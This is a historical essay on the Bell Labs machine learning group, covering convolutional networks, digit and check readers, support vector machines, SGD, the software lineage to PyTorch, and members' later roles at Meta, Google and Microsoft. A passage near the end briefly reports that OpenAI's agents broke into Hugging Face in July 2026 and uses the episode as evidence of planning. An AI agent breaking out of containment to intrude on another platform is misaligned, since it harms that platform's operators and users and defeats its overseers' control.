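# The Bell Labs machine learning researchers and their influence on today's AI labs

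## The Bell Labs group, what it built and how it dispersed

The Bell Labs machine learning researchers were a small group of physicists, engineers and computer scientists who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey, from the mid-1980s. They wrote programs that learned from examples to read handwriting. Two of their methods, convolutional networks and support vector machines, later spread throughout the field. Members of the group went on to lead or shape research elsewhere: Yann LeCun and Léon Bottou at Facebook (now Meta), Corinna Cortes and much later Isabelle Guyon at Google, Patrice Simard at Microsoft, Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal, and Bernhard Schölkopf at Germany's Max Planck Society.

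In *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* (2023), the historian Harry Law dates the group to 1984, when Richard Howard and Larry Jackel founded the Adaptive Systems Research Department. Both men came from hardware, where Howard ran microelectronics research and Jackel ran research on device structures. AT&T described the department's goal as building large, densely connected silicon networks modelled on nerve cells. The group's first major publication on neural networks, in 1987, was about chips.

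AT&T also stopped being a monopoly in 1984. In January 1982 it had agreed with the US government to give up its local telephone companies in return for the right to sell computers. The Washington Post estimated that its assets fell from about $152 billion to $34 billion. Narain Gehani, a Bell Labs insider, describes the effect on research in a book reviewed in *The Decline of a Research Jewel* (Fox, 2003). Under the monopoly, regulators had let AT&T charge telephone customers slightly more to cover the cost of Bell Labs. Afterwards AT&T paid for the labs out of its own profits and wanted products in return. Gehani thinks the old academic culture still lasted until the late 1980s. Reading handwritten digits suited a laboratory in that position because it was a manageable scientific problem with obvious customers in the Postal Service and the banks.

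### How the networks work

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed function that keeps the result within a set range. In a digit reader, the first inputs are the brightnesses of the pixels, and the last layer has one unit for each of the ten digits. The digit whose unit has the highest output is the answer. Nobody sets the weights by hand. Training starts with random weights, runs a labelled example through the network, and computes a "loss", a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer.

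Backpropagation is the method that works out how each weight should change to reduce the loss. It begins at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards, one layer at a time, so that the calculation for each layer reuses the results from the layer after it. A single backward pass yields the gradient for every weight, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. The program then adjusts each weight *w* by the rule

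*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × gradient,

where *η* is a small step size. If the loss rises twice as fast as some weight does, the gradient is 2, and with *η* at 0.01 the weight drops by 0.02. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes this adjustment after one example or a small batch, without waiting for a pass through all the data.

Backpropagation predates the group's work in Holmdel. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces its basic idea to control theory in the early 1960s and credits David Rumelhart and others with popularizing it in the 1980s. LeCun had worked on his own version. He spent a year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, one of Rumelhart's co-authors, then moved to Bell Labs in 1988 (Understanding AI, *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*).

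LeCun and his colleagues adapted such a network to images. If every pixel in a 16 × 16 image connects to every unit in an 8 × 8 grid, the layer needs 256 × 64 = 16,384 weights. Connecting each unit only to its own 5 × 5 patch of the image cuts that to 64 × 25 = 1,600. In a convolutional network, all 64 units also share the same 25 weights, so the layer needs only 25 (leaving aside biases, the constants that each unit adds to its sum). The shared weights form a filter that responds to one small pattern, such as the end of a pen stroke. The program applies the filter at 64 positions, two pixels apart, and the results form a "feature map" of where the pattern occurs.

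The saving matters because a network with few free weights is less able to memorise a training set of a few thousand examples. A pattern that helps in one corner of an image is also likely to help in another. Real networks use several filters and stack further layers on top. Between these layers, they average neighbouring values so that a slightly shifted digit produces nearly the same result. Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 already had much of this layout. The Holmdel group trained all the filters by backpropagation, which Fukushima had not done.

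### Reading ZIP codes

The group's data came from US ZIP codes on envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The first system, described in *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988), relied heavily on human design. It thinned each pen stroke to a narrow line and slid 49 hand-made templates over the result to find features such as stroke ends. It then condensed the output into 18 coarse maps and passed these to a small network with 40 units in its middle layer. On a collection of about 10,000 digits, the system misread about 6%. When it rejected the 14% of images with the least clear-cut scores, the error on the rest fell to 1%. The second figure is more useful commercially, because a letter sent to the wrong town costs more than one passed to a clerk.

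LeCun's first convolutional network for the task replaced the templates with filters learned from pixels. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) reported a 5% error on 2,007 test digits, after training on 7,291 others. The drop from Denker and colleagues' 6% is hard to interpret because they reported no split of their digits into training and test sets.

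Law dates a successor network with a 3.4% error rate to 1990, but *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) already reports that figure. (LeCun then wrote his name as two words.) Most of the apparent one-third drop from 5% came from a change in the test set. The group had added 700 printed digits to the 2,007 handwritten ones, and the network got every printed digit right. An error rate of 3.4% on 2,707 digits is about 92 mistakes, all on handwritten digits, so the error rate on handwriting was about 4.6%. That is roughly ten fewer mistakes than before on the original test set.

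The paper's network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 free parameters. The group had started from a design with four times as many free parameters and pruned it with a technique called "optimal brain damage", which removes the weights that affect the error least.

Quite different methods set the next records. Léon Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that he joined in 1991 and reached an error rate of 3.3% using local learning, which he developed with Vladimir Vapnik. Vapnik was a statistician from the Soviet Union and a co-inventor of the support vector machine (a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin). Local learning trains a small classifier for each new digit, using only the training examples most similar to it. It was accurate but very slow. Bottou says Patrice Simard took the record three months later with an error rate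 of 2.5%.

The obvious way of comparing two images, adding up the squared differences between their pixels, may place a tilted 9 closer to a 4 than to an upright 9. To avoid this, Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance* (1992), picked seven changes that leave a digit's identity alone, including shifting, rotating, scaling and thickening the stroke. For each image, they computed the direction in which the pixel values begin to change under each of the seven. These directions define a flat surface through the image, and the "tangent distance" between two images is the shortest distance between their surfaces. Finding it is a standard least-squares problem. The surfaces are accurate only for small changes, so a 6 stays close to a slightly turned 6 without being mistaken for a 9. The program kept 9,709 labelled examples in memory and gave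 each new digit the label of its nearest neighbour.

The paper reports an error rate of 2.6%, or 2.4% after a small correction, so Bottou's recollection of 2.5% is close. The plain pixel distance gave 5.9% on the same 2,007 digits. Simard and colleagues credit 3.3% to the group's best neural network, while Bottou remembers 3.3% as the error rate at which local learning beat every earlier system. The two accounts do not quite agree unless the network's result came after the local learning result.

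Two members of the group also set the human benchmark by labelling the test digits by hand, and they got 2.5% wrong. The program had matched people on this test. The order of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6 is not meaningful, because 2.5% of 2,007 is 50 digits, and chance alone would move such a figure by about a third of a percentage point either way. Two colleagues from the same laboratory are also a small sample for estimating human performance. Much of the remaining error came from the data. Le Cun and colleagues had found that about half of their network's mistakes came from digits that were badly cut out of the ZIP code, and another quarter from wrong labels.

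### Reading checks

Reading checks for banks was a larger commercial opportunity than reading envelopes. According to the 1998 paper, a machine for reading the amount on a check paid for itself once it read half the checks correctly with no more than 1% wrong, leaving the rest to human operators. Besides recognizing digits well, the machine had to find the amount among the dates and serial numbers and split it into characters.

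LeCun and colleagues handled this by considering several guesses at once. One module finds regions of the check that might hold the amount, and the next finds possible ways to cut each region into characters. A convolutional network called LeNet-5 then scores every piece as a possible character or as rubbish, a grammar of valid amounts rules out impossible strings, and the last module selects the reading with the lowest total penalty. Each stage passes its guesses to the next as a graph, a set of points and links in which every path is one possible reading. The system is therefore called a "graph transformer network". It is unrelated to the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

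The scheme was attractive because backpropagation could run through the whole chain, so an error in the final amount would also adjust the earlier modules. On 646 machine-printed business checks, the system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor read 68% correctly at the same error rate. LeCun and colleagues acknowledged that training the whole chain contributed little to this gain, since they had trained only a small subset of the parameters that way. They credited a bigger network with more data, better use of the grammar, and a framework that made tuning easy.

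NCR built the check reader into its bank equipment, and several US banks began using it in June 1996. "Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition" gives its volume as several million checks per day in the abstract but millions per month in the introduction, a roughly thirtyfold difference, so the true figure is uncertain. Even at the lower figure, the reader was a serious commercial product well before neural networks became popular again.

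### Whose work was it?

Law objects that the group and its employer, by talking of brains and perception, made the networks seem to read on their own and hid the people they depended on. These were the contractors who photographed envelopes and separated the digits, and the clerks who dealt with what the machine could not read. He quotes a trade journalist who wrote of neural networks in 1991, "They think like you and me." He also objects to the group's use of the phrase "minimal preprocessing" for data that had already gone through a good deal of handling.

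This criticism is fair of the publicity, but less so of the technical papers. Denker and colleagues state that Postal Service contractors located the ZIP codes and made the first separation into digits, and they insist in their conclusion that "old-fashioned engineering" was indispensable. Le Cun and colleagues name the contractors' published method and call some of the steps very hard tasks. The check paper's definition of success includes the human operators. The group could also be frank in the press. In 1993, Craig Nohl of Bell Labs told the San Francisco Chronicle that a quarter of handwritten ZIP codes still went to a human for sorting.

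The 6% system of 1988 worked on the output of those 49 hand-made templates. Law mistakenly says it worked on raw bitmaps of the digits, where the error was at least five times higher. His account credits the network with what people had designed, which weakens his own argument.

The criticism is still partly valid, though. The two ZIP-code papers disclose the labour, but neither indicates how many people prepared the digits, how long it took, or what it cost, so readers could not have found out how much of the achievement was data preparation.

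### The break-up

AT&T announced a second breakup, this one voluntary, in 1995 and carried it out in 1996. The equipment business became Lucent Technologies and took the Bell Labs name and most of the laboratory. AT&T kept a research arm, AT&T Labs, which competed hard for the computer scientists, mathematicians and speech researchers. By 1998 LeCun and Bottou were working there.

For a few years AT&T's lab was a very good place to do research. About 80% of its work was aimed eight to ten years ahead, according to The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004). Then the technology boom ended, and AT&T's spending on research and development fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002. In January 2002 the company laid off about 200 researchers, nearly half the core research staff. Others chose to leave, and several complained about restrictions on publishing and having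 to pay their own way to conferences.

AT&T was also strong in the subject outside the Holmdel group. Michael Kearns ran a separate artificial intelligence group of about 15 people at AT&T Labs from 1997 to 2001. In an October 2005 email to a reporter at The Star-Ledger, he wrote that many had regarded his group as the strongest in the world, or at least level with the best. He was judging his own team and offered no measure to support the claim. He attributed the group's strength to the way AT&T hired. Once the company chose a field, he wrote, it would hire many people in it, whereas a university department that hired one AI researcher was unlikely to hire another the next year.

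The dates suggest that not all of the people who later shaped the big AI laboratories left Bell Labs because of the layoffs.

| Researcher | Role and years at Bell Labs or AT&T Labs | Next employer |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Postdoc, 1992–93 | University of Montreal |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Visiting doctoral student, mid-1990s | GMD FIRST, a public research institute in Berlin |
| Isabelle Guyon | Researcher, late 1980s to 1996 | Her own consulting practice |
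| Patrice Simard | Researcher, 1991–98 | Microsoft |
| Yann LeCun | Researcher from 1988, department head from 1996, left 2002 | NEC's research laboratory in Princeton, then New York University |
| Léon Bottou | Researcher, 1991–92 and 1995–2002 | Neuristique, a French software company, after the first stay; NEC after the second |
| Vladimir Vapnik | Researcher, 1990–2002 | NEC |
| Corinna Cortes | Researcher, early 1990s to 2003 | Google |

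Bengio and Schölkopf were never permanent staff, and their stays would have ended regardless of what AT&T did. Simard left for Microsoft while AT&T Labs was still flourishing. Guyon left in the year of the split, which may or may not have been a factor. The other four left in 2002 or 2003, plausibly because of the cuts, although the dates alone don't establish whether they were laid off or took better offers. Three of those four went first to another corporate laboratory in New Jersey. LeCun joined Facebook in December 2013, almost twelve years after the layoffs.

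With gaps that long, a famous name on a later staff list is weak evidence of what came from Holmdel. The group could have influenced later labs in four ways, which leave different kinds of evidence. Methods such as convolutional networks and SGD can be traced through papers and code. The students and colleagues whom the researchers hired or trained appear in employment records and author lists. Ways of choosing problems and running a research group are known mostly from the recollections of the people who ran those groups. Finally, former members used their standing to argue publicly for a view of what AI should become.

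## LeCun and Bottou at Facebook

LeCun and Bottou moved from AT&T Labs to NEC's research laboratory in Princeton in 2002. LeCun soon left and became a professor at New York University (NYU) in 2003. He kept that post when Facebook hired him in December 2013 to set up FAIR. He ran FAIR until 2018, then served as the company's chief AI scientist until he left in late 2025. Bottou stayed at NEC until 2010, according to his own *Biography*, and then spent five years at Microsoft, where he worked partly on advertising. He was at FAIR from March 2015 to February 2026 and is now a visiting scholar at the Flatiron Institute in New York. The two men worked together at FAIR for longer than they had at AT&T.

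### From SN to PyTorch

Most AI researchers write and train their networks in PyTorch, a software library that Facebook released in 2017. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio* (2019), LeCun describes the principle behind such libraries. A researcher builds a learning machine by joining trainable blocks, "a bit like Lego bricks", in a graph. LeCun credits Bottou with the idea.

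Each block computes an output from its input and its weights. In the backward pass, it receives the rate at which the final error changes with its output and uses it to work out the rates for its input and its weights. Suppose one block multiplies its input *x* by a weight *w* to give *y*, and the next computes the error (*y* − 5)². With *x* = 2 and *w* = 3, *y* is 6 and the error is 1. The error block passes back 2 × (6 − 5) = 2. The multiplying block multiplies this by *x* to get the rate for its weight, 4, and by *w* to get the rate for its input, 6, which it passes to the block before it. Each block's calculations use only its own input, its weights and the rate passed back to it, so a researcher can rearrange the blocks without redoing any calculus.

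LeCun and Bottou put this into practice in SN, a neural network simulator that they began in 1987 on an Amiga home computer and described in *SN* (Bottou and Le Cun, 1988). Bottou recalls in *Neuristique s.a* that the first version already had fast SGD and convolutional networks, but according to the project history of Lush, SN's successor, LeCun added networks with shared weights only in the 1988 version. Either way, the software predates the group's ZIP-code results. The check reader ran on AT&T's internal version of SN. In 2001 AT&T released its code under the GPL, a licence that lets anyone use a program but requires modified versions to carry the same terms. Bottou and LeCun turned the released pieces into Lush at NEC the next year.

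Lush's influence on Torch7, PyTorch's predecessor, is well documented. Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2011) write in *Torch7* that SN and Lush were the main inspiration for its "Tensor", the multi-dimensional array that holds images, weights and other data. They also believed SN and Lush had introduced the concept, but the programming language APL had arrays of any dimension in the 1960s. Koray Kavukcuoglu and Clément Farabet were students of LeCun, who recalled in a post on X (LeCun, 2026) that both had started out using Lush and reused its names for array operations, which Soumith Chintala then kept in PyTorch.

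There is no sign that Bell Labs code also made its way to Facebook. PyTorch's copyright notice lists owners going back to 2001, the earliest being Idiap, a Swiss research institute where Ronan Collobert and others wrote the first Torch. The notice names Bottou for code from 2006 to 2010, when he was at NEC, but does not list AT&T. Copying from Lush would also have been legally awkward, because Lush was under the GPL and PyTorch has a much more permissive licence. Torch started as a separate project, and *SN code* (2024), a guide to running the old software, lists a Torch package among Lush's add-ons.

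PyTorch's design also drew on other sources. Chintala, one of its creators, explains in *PyTorch's design origins* (2023) that his team started in 2016 from Torch7's low-level numerical code but wrote the new design from scratch. Torch7 users spelled out the graph of blocks themselves, whereas PyTorch builds the graph as an ordinary Python program runs, which makes it much easier to experiment with. Chintala credits torch-autograd and Chainer, a Japanese library, as strong inspirations. Farabet co-wrote torch-autograd, so LeCun's laboratory contributed to it, but Chintala traces its central idea to a separate library by Ryan Adams and colleagues. Some of those colleagues went on to create JAX, a rival to PyTorch.

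Facebook AI goes further and says that "every deep learning software platform" is based on LeCun and Bottou's principle, naming Google's TensorFlow as well as PyTorch. This correctly describes how the platforms work, but the claim that their designs came from LeCun and Bottou needs more evidence. Programmers could arrive at the same design from automatic differentiation, the general technique of computing derivatives by program. Seppo Linnainmaa published the backward version of it in 1970. For PyTorch, the sources establish a line of people, names and array design from SN, which began on an Amiga, and a block structure that passed through Torch7.

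### The case for stochastic gradient descent

Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed SGD in 1951. Bottou later explained why such a crude method should beat more precise ones when there is plenty of data.

SGD applies the weight update described earlier to one randomly chosen example *i* at a time:

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − *η*ₖ ∇*f*ᵢ(*w*ₖ),

where *k* counts the steps and ∇*f*ᵢ is the gradient of the loss on that one example. The step size *η* may change from one step to the next. Full-batch training replaces ∇*f*ᵢ with the average gradient over all *n* examples. With a million examples, one full-batch step therefore costs a million gradient calculations. For the same work, SGD takes a million steps, most of them in only roughly the right direction.

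In *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), Bottou, Frank Curtis and Jorge Nocedal give a simple reason to prefer SGD's rough steps. If a training set consists of ten copies of a smaller one, the best weights are the same for both, but each full-batch step takes ten times as much computation, while an SGD step takes no more than before. Real data sets don't repeat exactly, but large ones contain a lot of near-repetition.

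They also compared SGD with L-BFGS, a sophisticated full-batch method, on a text classification task. Over ten passes through the data, SGD reduced the loss far faster. The comparison somewhat overstates SGD's advantage, since they first had to run it repeatedly to find a good step size. SGD also slowed drastically after a pass or two. Nearly all examples push the weights in the same direction until the weights get close to their best values, when the examples start to push in different directions and the steps begin to cancel out.

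In theory, full-batch training needs work proportional to *n* log(1/*ε*) to get within *ε* of the lowest possible training loss, under favourable assumptions about the shape of the loss. SGD needs work proportional to 1/*ε*, whatever the size of the data set. Ignoring constants, with *ε* at 0.001 and a million examples, full-batch training needs about 6.9 million units of work and SGD needs 1,000. With only 100 examples, full-batch training needs less work than SGD, about 690 units compared with 1,000.

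But the aim of training is to do well on new examples, so a very low training loss may not be worth paying for. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, which Bottou wrote while at NEC, divide the error on new data, beyond the unavoidable minimum, into

*E* = *E*app + *E*est + *E*opt.

The ZIP-code reader can illustrate the terms. Even with ideal weights, a network of that design would misread some digits that a better design would get right (approximation error, *E*app). The best weights for the 7,291 training digits are not quite the best for all digits (estimation error, *E*est). Training may also stop before it finds the best weights for the training digits (optimization error, *E*opt). A bigger network lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error, which adding training examples reduces.

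If examples are scarce and computing time is not, it makes sense to train until the optimization error is negligible. If time is the constraint, reducing that error further leaves less time to process new examples. Bottou and Bousquet calculated how the time needed grows as the target error shrinks. For SGD, cutting the target tenfold takes about ten times as long. Full-batch training takes somewhat more than ten times as long in the best case and more than a hundred times as long in the worst. They concluded that the stochastic methods learned best despite being the worst at optimization.

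Bottou and Bousquet's proof assumes a loss with a single valley and a model that is linear in its weights. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the result is a good explanation of why SGD works for them but not a guarantee. Bottou and Bousquet also acknowledge that experimenters had already noticed the effect. It would be hard to show that any laboratory adopted SGD because of their paper rather than because it worked when tried. Still, today's language models are a clear case of learning limited by computing time, and their developers train them with variants of SGD, using batches of many examples because graphics chips can process these in parallel.

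### LeCun's students

None of the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic belonged to the Bell Labs group, and most were children when AT&T split up in 1996. LeCun is connected to these companies through NYU.

According to the alumni list of CBLL, LeCun's laboratory at NYU, Kavukcuoglu was a master's and then doctoral student there from 2005 to 2010, and Raia Hadsell was a student from 2003 to 2008. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind while it was still a small London company, became its chief technology officer, and in 2025 became Google's chief AI architect. Hadsell became a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, did his doctorate at NYU under LeCun and Rob Fergus. Diederik Kingma, also on OpenAI's founding team, worked with LeCun at NYU before his own doctorate and later co-developed Adam, one of the most widely used variants of SGD.

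These are senior people, but knowing who supervised a student reveals little about what the student learned from the supervisor. Kavukcuoglu's case is the best documented because his work on Torch can be traced. PyTorch's copyright notice credits him at NEC and then, from 2012 to 2014, at DeepMind, so he kept working on Torch after changing employers. Hadsell's and Zaremba's employment records alone aren't enough to separate LeCun's influence from everything else they learned at NYU and afterwards.

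FAIR drew heavily on old colleagues. Vapnik joined in 2014 and Bottou a few months later. Collobert and Jason Weston, who had worked with Bottou at NEC, also joined.

### Running FAIR like Bell Labs

LeCun got his idea of management from Bell Labs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with a Google executive, he says that he saw "a bit of the magic" there and tried to produce it at FAIR. His approach was to hire the best people, give them what they needed, point them in a good direction "and get out of the way". He thinks managers who steer too closely will get only the results they expected.

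He also argues for publishing nearly everything. Researchers inside a company can fool themselves, and he has seen ideas rise through a hierarchy and look amazing because nobody had tried to check them. Good scientists, he says, won't join a laboratory that forbids them to discuss their work. Their research may take twenty years to affect a product, so they need an earlier reward. Publication also helps managers, who are poor judges of long-term research but can notice when outsiders start citing a paper or using code. LeCun makes an exception for work close to a product, where he accepts that a company may want to protect its competitive advantage.

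FAIR continued the Bell Labs group's habit of publishing its methods in detail, but it released software more openly. AT&T kept its version of SN in-house until 2001, while Neuristique, which Bottou had helped to found, sold another version. Facebook made PyTorch free from the start. It also released fastText, a tool for representing words, and in 2023 the weights of Llama, a language model from FAIR, at first only to researchers. If LeCun's time at Bell Labs influenced this approach, it may have been by showing him the drawbacks of keeping code closed.

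LeCun has also argued that a laboratory like this needs a parent company that dominates its market. Such a company can wait a decade for results and worries less about a competitor using them first. AT&T fits the argument well, since its laboratory flourished under the monopoly and shrank once the money ran short.

FAIR fits less well. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organization, including some at FAIR, but spared the new team that was building its most advanced models. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in November that he was leaving. Bottou left in February 2026. Meta was not short of money and dominated social media as much as ever, but it was behind in AI, and its managers chose to spend on catching up. Dominance may be necessary for a laboratory like FAIR, but it wasn't enough. FAIR did well for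 about a decade even though Meta never dominated AI itself, so a lack of dominance there doesn't explain what changed.

### AMI Labs and the case against language models

LeCun's next step also departs from his own rule. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that has investors but no established business to support long-term research. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts its funding at $1.03 billion, and Dina reports a seed round of about $1 billion. AMI stands for "advanced machine intelligence", LeCun's name for the sort of intelligence that people and animals have, which includes understanding the physical world and being able to plan.

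The company is working on world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and an action. A robot with a good world model could try out sequences of actions inside the model and carry out the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal.

LeCun objects to the obvious way of building one, which is to predict the next frame of a video as a language model predicts the next word, because there are too many possible frames to assign each a probability. A language model can do this for every entry in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments. But the number of possible frames has over 150,000 digits, even for a small black-and-white video of 256 × 256 pixels with 256 shades of grey. Most of the detail is also unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

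His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each observation into a shorter list of numbers, and a predictor uses the present observation's list to estimate the next one. Training reduces the gap between the predicted list and the actual one, so the encoder can drop unpredictable details. But if the encoder drops everything and produces the same list for every input, the predictor is always right and has learned nothing. LeCun calls this "collapse", and preventing it is the main difficulty of the method.

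AMI may be less open than FAIR was. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch story, uses AMI as its main example of secrecy. That is weak evidence, and Tech Times describes preprints from LeCun's circle in late May. Still, secrecy would be a striking change for LeCun, who has said that unpublished work isn't research.

LeCun's view of language models is narrower than the phrase "dead end" suggests. He accepts that they are useful, and he has no doubt that machines will one day match people in every domain. But he told Manyika, and said again on stage in Paris in July 2026, that language models alone won't reach that level. Besides having difficulty with noisy physical data, he argues, a pure language model writes its answer one piece at a time without searching for a good one, and has no world model to plan with. He also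 thinks developers can never train it on enough questions, because there will always be an unusual one on which a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

Results in mathematics have since strongly challenged that last point. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof that month in "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding", along with a version that a computer can check line by line. In November the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved with AI. Experts didn't know the answers to these problems, so they could not have supplied them in training.

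LeCun's argument partly allows for this. He told Manyika that a system can grade its own outputs when they are programs or proofs, since a computer can check those, and that some systems generate many candidates and select the best. He considers these systems "no longer pure LLMs" (large language models) and their search "very primitive". That is a fair technical distinction, but if a language model with search and self-checking no longer counts, then the claim that language models are a dead end doesn't apply to the systems that the leading companies actually build. Even if the search is primitive, it was good enough to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

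Planning is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun, who thinks many of the risks of AI are overblown, blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were doing exactly what they had been asked to do (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). That may explain who was to blame, but a break-in takes a series of steps, each chosen for what it makes possible next, and this is hard to describe as anything other than planning.

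These results don't address LeCun's argument about the physical world, where no program can check an answer and a robot can't try thousands of actions on real dishes. He argues in Paris that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online. The comparison is suggestive, though the amount of data reaching a child's eyes is a poor measure of what the child learns. The evidence for his alternative is also still thin. According to Tech Times, the May preprints gave a mathematical justification for JEPA's training target and found that current models remain brittle.

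## Cortes and Guyon at Google, Simard at Microsoft

While LeCun was developing convolutional networks at Bell Labs, other members of the group worked on a rival method, the support vector machine (SVM), which was more popular than neural networks for much of the 2000s. In 1992 Isabelle Guyon co-wrote the paper that introduced it, and in 1995 Corinna Cortes co-wrote the paper that made it practical. Both now work at Google. Patrice Simard worked on neural networks at Bell Labs and continued that work at Microsoft.

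### The support vector machine

Suppose a program has to tell 4s from 9s. It can treat each image as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and look for a boundary with the 4s on one side and the 9s on the other. Many boundaries may separate the training examples perfectly. *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, 1992) describes how to find the one with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest examples on either side. Only those nearest examples, called "support vectors", determine the boundary, so removing any other example doesn't move it.

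This gives a reason to expect good results on new data. If the program is trained on all the examples but one and then tested on the missing one, it can get that example wrong only if the example was a support vector in the full training set. If 200 of 7,300 examples are support vectors, repeating the test for every example gives an error rate of at most about 2.7%, however many dimensions the space has.

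A straight boundary often can't separate two classes. For example, if one class sits at −2 and 2 on a line and the other at 0, no single cut separates them. Adding *x*² as a second coordinate puts the first class at height 4 and the second at height 0, so a straight line can separate them. For images, the extra coordinates are products of pixel values, and there can be far too many to compute.

A kernel avoids the computation. The training algorithm needs only the dot product of each pair of examples (multiply matching coordinates and add up the results), and a kernel gives that number directly. For two single numbers *u* and *v*,

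(*uv* + 1)² = *u*²*v*² + 2*uv* + 1,

which is the dot product of (*u*², √2*u*, 1) and (*v*², √2*v*, 1). With *u* = 2 and *v* = 3, both sides are 49. The program computes the left side and never constructs the longer lists.

Vapnik had solved the widest-margin problem in Moscow by 1965, and Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had published on kernels there in 1964. Boser and colleagues later combined the two ideas at Bell Labs and tested the result on handwritten digits.

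Their version was very sensitive to odd examples near the boundary, such as a mislabelled digit. Boser and colleagues made use of this by ranking the examples with the most effect on the boundary, so that a person could delete the meaningless ones. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, found a more general solution, the "soft margin", which allows errors at a price. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, the program looks for the *w* and *b* that

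minimize ½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ*ξ*ᵢ

subject to *y*ᵢ(*w*·*x*ᵢ + *b*) ≥ 1 − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0.

The boundary lies where *w*·*x* + *b* = 0, and the margin extends 1/‖*w*‖ to each side, so a small *w* means a wide margin. The slack *ξ*ᵢ measures how far example *i* falls short of its own side of the margin. An example with a slack above 1 is on the wrong side of the boundary. The constant *C* sets the price of slack. (This is the simplest version. In their experiments, Cortes and Vapnik squared the total slack.)

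With two negative examples at 1 and 2.5 on a line, a positive one at 3, and *C* = 1, separating all three requires *w*·*x* + *b* to rise from −1 to +1 between 2.5 and 3. That takes *w* = 4, which makes the objective to be minimized ½ × 16 = 8. With *w* = 1 and *b* = −2, the boundary moves to 2 and the example at 2.5 is on the wrong side, with a slack of 1.5, but the objective falls to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. The optimum is slightly lower, at 1.875, but the comparison shows how minimizing the objective can favor a wide margin with one mistake over a narrow margin with none. With *C* = 10, the second candidate's objective would be 15.5, so separating all three would be the better choice.

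Minimizing the sum of the slacks is a convex problem, meaning that any local minimum is also a global one, and standard software can solve it. Cortes and Vapnik point out that minimizing the number of mistakes instead is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient way to solve it in general.

Cortes and Vapnik's SVMs with curved boundaries had error rates of 4.2% to 4.7% on the ZIP-code digits, compared with 5.1% for LeCun's first convolutional network. The comparison slightly favors the SVMs because Cortes and Vapnik straightened and smoothed the images first. They also left out Simard's tangent distance, which had already reached an error rate of 2.6%.

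The SVM's result on 10,000 other digits, after training on 60,000, is more impressive. Working from raw pixels, it had an error rate of 1.1%, the same as LeNet-4, a convolutional network that the group had refined through a series of experiments. Bottou and others who ran the benchmark remarked that the SVM would have done equally well if someone had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, because it had no built-in knowledge of which pixels were neighbours.

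That generality made SVMs easy to apply to new problems, but it also became a limitation. The designer chooses the kernel in advance, whereas a deep network learns its own features. Standard kernel training also compares examples in pairs, and a million examples make about half a trillion pairs. In a 2009 interview published by the Fondation Sciences Mathématiques de Paris, Cortes called SVMs one of the most popular techniques for building a classifier. SVMs are still useful for small data sets, but neural networks have replaced them for most work on images, speech and text. In 2023, Cortes told the computing society ACM that she was impressed by large language models, though deep learning still had no clear guarantee of performance on new data.

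### Cortes's laboratory in New York

Cortes first came to the Bell Labs group as a summer intern and spent most of her doctorate there. She left AT&T for Google in 2003, founded Google's research group in New York in 2004, and is now a vice-president of Google Research. She told ACM that the New York group began with "less than a handful of people". Google was preparing to go public, and at its California headquarters it was "all hands on deck". Their distance from headquarters gave the New York researchers time to write papers and go to conferences.

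Cortes describes a laboratory closer to products than FAIR was. Its problems come from Google's needs, but the researchers look for solutions general enough to publish. "A good project has two major outlets: a publication and a launch," she said in 2009. Google Research's *Google AI New York* gives the same two aims, with software libraries as the way to get results into products. The Bell Labs group similarly published its methods while banks used its check reader. Cortes says that the group shaped her career, but she doesn't trace her way of running a laboratory to it in either interview. LeCun's account of FAIR is much better evidence for that kind of influence.

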